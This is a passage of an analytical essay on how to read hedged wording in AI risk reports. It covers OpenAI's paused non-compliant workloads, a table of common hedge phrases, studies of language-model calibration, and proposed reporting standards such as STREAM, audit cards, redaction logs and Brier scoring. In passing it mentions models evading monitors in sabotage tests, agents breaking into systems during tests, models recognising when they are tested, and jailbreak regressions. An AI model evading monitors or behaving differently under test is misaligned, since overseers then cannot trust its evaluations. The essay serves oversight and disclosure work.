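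The second passage is about how OpenAI uses Astra internally. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced stricter rules, including encryption of the saved model and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a job. It then wrote that "workloads that were not compliant with these safeguards were paused" until they met the rules. So some internal work was breaking the new rules, and somebody stopped it.

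The passive leaves out who stopped the jobs. If the staff running them did so voluntarily, OpenAI was relying on its teams to report themselves, whereas a security team or an automatic control could also have caught a team that ignored the rules. OpenAI doesn't say how many workloads there were, how long they had been running or which safeguard they lacked. "Workload" could mean a large training run or one engineer's coding assistant.

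The sentence fits two very different accounts. OpenAI may have introduced strict rules, found that older jobs didn't meet them and stopped those jobs the same day, as a careful company would. Or agents with exceptional hacking ability may have run for weeks without the new monitoring. The number of workloads, the longest time any of them ran unmonitored, and whether anyone later searched their records would show which account is closer to the truth. Anthropic published figures of this kind about the gap in its weapons filters. The contents page of OpenAI's card lists alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but outside tests of how a model behaves don't reveal which of OpenAI's jobs ran without monitoring.

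The third passage contains a reasonable hedge. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, also published on September 1, cites an earlier assessment that Astra "might reach" the company's Critical level of hacking capability. After more tests, OpenAI wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". It defines that threshold as the ability of a suitably equipped model to discover new flaws and work out attacks on "many well-protected systems" without someone directing it at every stage. "Many" and "well-protected" are loose, but a security specialist could argue about whether a given model qualifies.

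"Might" was a good word for the first statement because the model probably already had the ability, but OpenAI hadn't yet established that it did. Tests could settle whether the model met the threshold, and OpenAI replaced the hedge once it had the results. According to the Astra card, OpenAI strengthened its security once it decided that the model might be Critical, before it was sure.

"Might" in this passage could still have meant a 20% chance or an 80% chance, as "serious possibility" did to members of Kent's board, and one outcome can't show which was right. OpenAI also had less reason to be evasive about a capability than about a danger.

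### What common phrases commit the writer to

Most of these phrases have honest uses. The last column gives the question that does the most to separate those from the others.

| Phrase | What it commits the writer to | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no evidence of" | Knowing of no case | Where did they look, and for how long? |
| "We ruled out" | The thing is false for the version tested | Would the test have caught it? |
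| "We cannot rule out" | Almost nothing, since this is true of most dangers | Did the company add protections as if it were true? |
| "We believe" | Holding this opinion | What did they do to find out? |
| "Very low but not negligible" | A chance above zero | At what number would it become "low"? |
| "No meaningful uplift" | Help that falls short of a level the writer chose | Compared with what? |
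| "In line with current trends" | No larger change than the writer expected | How steep is the trend? |
| "On par with or better than" | No large decline from the model named | How big a decline still counts as par? |
| "Not statistically significant" | The test couldn't tell the difference from chance | How big a difference could it have detected? |
| "Consistent with our assessment" | No finding that contradicts the assessment | Which finding would have? |
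| "Could" or "may" | The thing is possible | Has it happened already? |
| "As appropriate" | Somebody will use their judgement | Who decides, and by what rule? |

### Reading too much into a hedge

Someone who applies these steps only to hedged sentences will penalize the companies that hedge. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its threshold for new kinds of weapon. A rival that wrote only "the model does not reach the threshold" would escape scrutiny, even if its evidence were weaker. Readers therefore need to ask the same questions of confident sentences, because a flat claim with no test behind it deserves less trust than a hedged claim with one.

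Readers can also imagine what an honest writer with the same evidence would have written. If it would have been much the same sentence, the wording is not a sign of evasion, although readers still lack the facts it leaves out. An honest manager might well have written OpenAI's sentence about paused workloads. Chan similarly thinks that exaggeration in press releases is not always deliberate, because measuring what a model can do is hard. He also thinks that specific claims about test scores are almost always correct, even when the headline misleads.

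A reader can also become so suspicious that no result would count in a company's favour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He takes this as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. He has some reason to expect misleading tests, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. But a critic who treats both worse and equal scores as bad news ought to specify in advance which scores would be good news, as Stein-Perlman asked the companies to do.

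Mowshowitz does give companies credit, and he praised OpenAI for reporting plainly that it had adjusted when the two models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI didn't say who noticed the problem. SecureBio, an outside tester, gave a fuller account of what may be a different change. It reported to OpenAI that an early variant rarely refused, and OpenAI then supplied one that refused every request on that test. SecureBio was free to publish these details and did so two weeks after the release, so a reader who had assumed that OpenAI was hiding something would have had reason to reconsider.

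### Whether a language model can do the reading

A language model is an obvious tool for reading a risk report of nearly 200 pages. Three studies from 2026 are relevant to how far readers can trust one with this task, though none of them used a risk report.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on the reverse task of turning numbers into words. Each model saw 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as a flood or an allergic reaction. It then chose one of the seven IPCC phrases to describe how likely the event was, and one of seven other phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", to describe how firm the prediction was. The main score, from 0 to 1, measured whether stronger words went with higher numbers.

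GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the words it chose were on average about 8 percentage points from their reference values. Most of the other models did much worse. For uncertainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the numbers. Another scoring method raised GPT-5.4's uncertainty score to 0.57, still far below its likelihood score. A rating such as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" requires a reader to interpret both parts.

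Most of the nine models were small, and OpenAI has since released several models stronger than GPT-5.4, so the best models of December 2026 may do better. But GPT-5.4 gave the same answer every time it saw the same uncertainty question, despite its low score, so getting the same reply twice from any model doesn't show that the reply is correct.

The second study is about the words a model uses in its own answers, which matters if people read a model's summary instead of the report. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked 13 models questions from 11 collections. They measured a model's confidence by having it answer each question repeatedly and counting how often the answers contradicted one another. They then calculated the average confidence that went with each hedge, such as "I think".

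The hedges were fairly consistent within one type of question. When researchers used GPT-5's hedges to predict its confidence, they were off by 11 percentage points on average within one type of question, and by 26 points when they applied the same meanings to a different type. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 8 and 12 points, partly because its hedges all stood for similar levels of confidence. So a model's "probably" may mean something different in a summary of weapons tests than in a summary of a court case, and it adds more undefined wording to the company's own.

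A third study, *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), suggests which part of a document to give a model. Thelwall had an OpenAI model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract and conclusions. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference. If risk reports follow the same pattern, a model that reads only the executive summary will miss the caveats. Thelwall used only one model, and he didn't compare its ratings with those of human readers because he wanted to know how a model would interpret the text.

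These results favour giving a model the whole document and a narrow task. It can go through the nine steps for a chosen sentence, copy out the passage that answers each one, and write "not given" where it finds none. It can also list every change between two versions of a framework. Using a model from a company other than the report's author avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but doesn't remove every bias. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it summarised for the Hugging Face investigators.

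The model shouldn't supply the missing numbers. If a company never defined "low" and a model gives "about 2%", the figure comes from how people generally use the word and isn't evidence of what the company's staff believed. The reader also has no way to check the 2%, whereas they can check a copied passage by searching the document for it.

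## Reporting standards that would make vagueness harder

Readers who work through the nine steps often end up writing "not given" beside the fact that would answer their question. Only the company can supply it, and several researchers have proposed standards that would require companies to disclose such facts. Each standard would prevent some kinds of vague wording, but a determined company could get around any one of them.

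### Required fields for test results

STREAM, short for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a checklist for the part of a system card that describes tests. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in 2025 after consulting people in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, a few of which are alternatives to one another. For example, developers have to report the number of questions, the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and how human experts did on the same test.

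STREAM's criteria on interpreting results do the most to prevent vague wording. A developer has to state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, what would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether its staff disagreed about what the results meant. Under these criteria, OpenAI, which described o3 as "on the cusp" of its threshold, would have had to say what score would have put the model over it.

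Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

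For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three companies had somewhere met the standard at least partly, so each company could have improved a great deal by copying the others. None of them printed an example question, fully described how its testers got the best performance out of the model, or gave concrete conditions that would prove its conclusion wrong.

Two cases from Reed and colleagues show how a missing field can change a reader's conclusion. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asks for one right answer per question.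 SecureBio later gave both models the version it recommends, which requires finding every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio had not yet published that recommendation when OpenAI released o3, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

The scores involve some subjective judgement, but two analysts rated most tests separately and the team invited the companies to dispute the results. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores can't show whether a checklist changes what companies write. Scoring the same companies' 2026 cards the same way would show whether it does.

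A company could meet every STREAM criterion and still be vague. STREAM doesn't yet cover red-teaming or experiments on how much a model helps people, so a developer could base its verdict on those. It could also give a falsification condition too loose to test, as it could under the European code.

### Who did the checking

Companies often support a rating by mentioning outside testers, as Anthropic did when it wrote that METR's findings were "consistent with" its assessment. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues propose that every report of outside testing disclose who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access, time and money they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The testers would also have to explain their choices, assumptions and limitations.

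Twenty reports from 2023 to 2025 averaged 0.86 when each of these points was scored from 0 to 2. They scored lowest on how testers were chosen and paid (0.15) and on access and resources (0.35). Twelve of the 20 described the testers' expertise, but only three described their background.

The scoring measures openness but not quality, so a report can get full marks for review by admitting that nobody reviewed the work and justifying that. An audit card would stop a company from writing "external experts tested the model" without saying more, but the company could still choose friendly experts and disclose their names.

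METR already publishes some of this information. Its list of past evaluations marks each one as a partnership with the developer or as having no company involvement.

Forms of this kind tend to go unfilled, so *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses software to assemble the record from published results. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

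The tool also traces a headline score to the subset of questions and the scoring rule behind it, which makes comparisons with an unstated baseline easier to catch. But it can only collect published information, and a judgement such as "low" has no test score behind it to trace.

### Numbers beside the ratings

The simplest fix for an undefined rating is a fixed scale, with the probability range printed beside the word every time. The IPCC and US intelligence scales don't suit catastrophic risk because they have almost no categories below 1%. A more suitable scale might look like this, though the boundaries here are invented.

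| Rating | Chance of the stated outcome within 12 months |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Very low | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Moderate | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| High | Above 1 in 10 |

The "very low" and "low" bands each span a factor of 100 because nobody can estimate these risks precisely. Even with bands this wide, when Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, readers would have learned that it now thought the chance was above 1 in 10,000.

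The standard would have to specify the outcome and the period as well as the words. On this scale, a 2% risk per year is "moderate", but a company could restate it as a monthly risk of about 0.17% and call it "low". It could also narrow the outcome, as with the August category, which covered only deliberate harm by a model. The scale would make claims comparable, but a company could still pick a lower band than its staff believed was accurate.

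### Past events in the past tense

A reporting standard could require companies to give the number of cases, the dates and where they looked whenever they write "could" or "may" about something that has already happened. OpenAI would then have to report how often GPT-6 Astra evaded its monitors in sabotage tests, instead of writing that models like Astra "could evade" them.

The most important requirement is that a company say where it looked, because one that never searches its records can truthfully report no known cases. Anthropic's account of its hacking tests would meet the standard, since it includes the number of runs reviewed and the number with unauthorised access. The phrase "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", in Anthropic's prospectus, discloses that circumvention has happened but not how many times.

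### Logs of what a company removed

METR's March 2026 review of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report contains the beginnings of a redaction log. Anthropic had removed five passages and footnoted a reason for each, and METR read the removed passages and checked the reasons. Four footnotes cited intellectual property. METR accepted these labels overall, but noted that one passage contained commercially sensitive material and no intellectual property. It thought the fifth footnote, which cited "public safety reasons", should also have mentioned operational security. METR judged that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk.

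In its report on four companies in early 2026, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. Every risk report could include a one-sentence statement like this, signed by an outsider who has read the full text.

A company that publishes a redaction log can't hide how much a conclusion depends on secret evidence, but some redactions are hard to log. METR wrote in November that describing certain redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to protect. A log also doesn't catch wording that was vague from the first draft, and neither does California's redaction rule.

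### Scoring old claims

None of these rules gives a company much reason to state the probability it really believes. Keeping score could. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

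N is the number of forecasts, p is each stated probability and o is each outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the invented example below, a company makes ten forecasts for the six months after a risk report.

| Event | Stated chance | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider defeats the weapons filters | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| An agent breaks into an outside system during a test | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
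| Staff find that a filter had been off for a week or more | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| The next model beats experts on a named virology test | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The next model crosses the automated research threshold | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| The next model recognises tests more often than this one | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| An outside reviewer rejects a rating | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| The company misses a dated security goal | 40% | No | 0.16 |
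| An outsider gains use of an unreleased model | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| The company withdraws a model for safety reasons | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 2.05, so the score is 0.205, only slightly better than saying 50% every time. The second and third forecasts, both about the company's own failures, account for 1.45 of the total. The company predicts its models well but its own mistakes badly, so readers should discount its reassurances about safeguards.

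If the company had written "low" for the third event, nobody could have scored the forecast, because the company could choose what "low" meant after the event happened. The penalty would be 0.98 if "low" meant 1%, but 0.36 if it meant 40%. Anthropic's "moderate confidence" that it would meet a goal on its safety roadmap can't be scored either, even though it met the goal. A word can acquire a meaning if a company uses it often enough about events that can be checked. If a company rated 50 events "low" and ten of them happened, then "low" has meant about 20% in its reports.

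Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by stating the probability they believe. For a single forecast, though, the benefit is small. A company that believes an event has a 12% chance of happening can expect a score of 0.1056 if it publishes 12%, and 0.1177 if it publishes 1%. It takes many forecasts to expose the understatement. If the company's private estimates are accurate, about 12 of every 100 such events would happen when it had predicted one.

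We will never get those numbers from catastrophes. Suppose five companies each run a 1% risk of catastrophe every year for ten years. There is about a 60% chance that none happens, and then a company that had always claimed a risk of one in a million would score better than one that had correctly reported 1%. If a catastrophe did happen, the score would matter far less than the harm.

So the events to score are the nearer ones in the table, and companies already forecast some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the material it saw at Anthropic included forecasts of a future model's metrics. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Such predictions fit within STREAM, which has a criterion for reporting expected performance in the near future. If companies published their forecasts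 with dates, outsiders could score them.

An outside body should set the forecasting questions, because companies would try to choose easy ones. It should also determine the outcomes, because a company that forecast a 10% chance of finding a gap in its filters could protect its score by not looking. A good record on near-term events would be modest evidence that a company's catastrophe estimates are reliable, since those depend on different judgements, but a bad record would be stronger evidence that they are not. If events a company rates at 10% happen half the time, readers have no reason to trust its estimate of one in a million.

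### Outsiders who can publish

Someone who has read a company's internal estimates can notice when its public wording is softer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which would publish its results. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see that material and report their reasoning. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also work as evaluators.

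EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' review. It can require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into them. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise, but unlike a bank, it can end the examination. It has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

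METR's first results came out on November 5. METR said Anthropic's rights covered "any non-public information", a broader description than EconoTimes had given. Older terms may have applied because the work began in August, or the categories may be very wide.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and he wants Congress to subpoena the rest.

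The arrangement still exposed vague wording in Anthropic's public August report, which described the speed-up of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible, but people who had only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

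*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), again written in a personal capacity, had argued six weeks earlier that having outsiders check companies' claims is premature, because the claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more concrete evidence first, and to treat the question as an open scientific problem. She thinks evaluators should publish enough evidence for readers to form their own view, so that readers have to trust the evaluators' honesty but not their judgement.

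She gives three reasons. Companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry would gain less from speed and could push for different trade-offs. Finally, readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She admits that perfect openness is impossible, since her own team published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code.

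By that standard, METR's November assessment fell well short, though not by METR's choice. Cotra wants evidence published partly because competitors would learn from it, and Anthropic withholds it for the same reason. This conflict is smaller for evidence about safeguards, such as how often monitors miss an agent's misbehaviour, than for evidence about how to speed up research. A standard could require companies to publish the first kind and let them redact the second.

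The other standards are still useful even if she is right. If Anthropic had published more evidence in August but kept the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2", readers would still have needed its estimate to see how close it was.

### A second prospectus

Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, covering the harm its products could do to everyone who isn't a shareholder. His register of AI risks, compiled in a research collaboration with Oxfam, focuses on harms people have already suffered. He mentions a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who labeled toxic content for a living. None of these cases is known to involve an Anthropic product, but a prospectus can leave out harms like these.

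For human oversight, he would have the company report who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. That is more specific than most of what system cards contain, and a customer could verify some of it.

Anthropic already has a related duty as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to balance profit with the public's interest. Delaware, where it is incorporated, requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti complains that its disclosures so far describe effort, not results. A Public Risk Statement could likewise fill up with programmes and partnerships. Buyers of shares can sue over a prospectus, and the people described in a Public Risk Statement would need some similar right. Otherwise the statement would be no more enforceable than a system card.

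### Four objections

Some staff will resist writing "1 in 5,000" because a number can make an opinion look like a measurement. METR's November estimate shows one way to handle this. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but METR reported that the team wasn't unanimous and that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. These ranges show the doubt more precisely than an adjective could. For catastrophes, a company could publish the highest and lowest estimates among its staff. The same practice would have exposed the disagreement on Sherman Kent's board. Headlines will drop the range, as Brinsa's did, but readers can still find it in the report.

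Stricter rules could also lead companies to publish less, which is the more serious danger while much of the disclosure is voluntary. A rule for every large developer would spread the disadvantages of candour among them, but a voluntary standard could leave the first company to adopt it worse off than its competitors. Forecasts of near-term events and the tense rule would be sensible places to start, because they require little new work and no estimate of the probability of a global catastrophe.

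Companies can also game templates. Staufer and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to game audits and to shape how others report them. A developer could fill in 28 fields with boilerplate and add 20 pages to a card that few readers finish now. The FDA responded to overlong drug labels in 2006 with a half-page of highlights at the front, and a risk report could summarize its ratings, ranges and past forecasts in the same way. Outsiders should do the scoring and sample the answers for quality, since ticked boxes are the easiest part to fake. Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face and one of the people behind *Evaluation Cards*, says in EconoTimes that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, whatever access the reviewers had.

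The security objection is strongest for detailed test results. A sample question about weapons could teach an attacker something, and any published question could end up in the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues reply that readers learn a lot from one example with the dangerous parts removed, that publishing it does little harm, and that OpenAI has published such examples. For details too sensitive to print, they gave a company credit if an outside party confirmed that the information existed. The objection barely applies to the ratings, since a rating such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

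### One sentence rewritten

Anthropic could have met these standards by expanding its August sentence about research speed, "not yet by a factor of 2", into a short paragraph. The 1.97 and the view that the central estimate was just below 2 are real, but the other figures are invented.

> As of July 15, 2026, we estimate that AI makes our research 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI. We think there is a 35% chance that the true figure is above 2. One of our leading indicators is at 1.97, and we think there is a 70% chance that it will pass 2.2 by January 15, 2027. If it does, we will conclude that we have passed 2 overall. We have removed the data behind these figures because it would help other developers go faster, but METR has read the removed data.

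The paragraph gives a baseline, a date, a probability and a result that would change the company's mind. It also marks a redaction and identifies who has seen the redacted material. Anyone could score the forecast in January, giving it 0.09 if the indicator had passed 2.2 and 0.49 if it had not. A company could still choose a flattering indicator, so METR's reading of the data matters.

Anthropic may have had an innocent reason to leave the number out of the August report. If its staff thought the central estimate was probably too high, "not yet by a factor of 2" was their honest best guess, and publishing 1.9 would have drawn headlines about a doubling they didn't believe had happened. Secrecy is a weaker explanation, because in November Anthropic let METR publish both the 1.97 and its own estimate of about 2.
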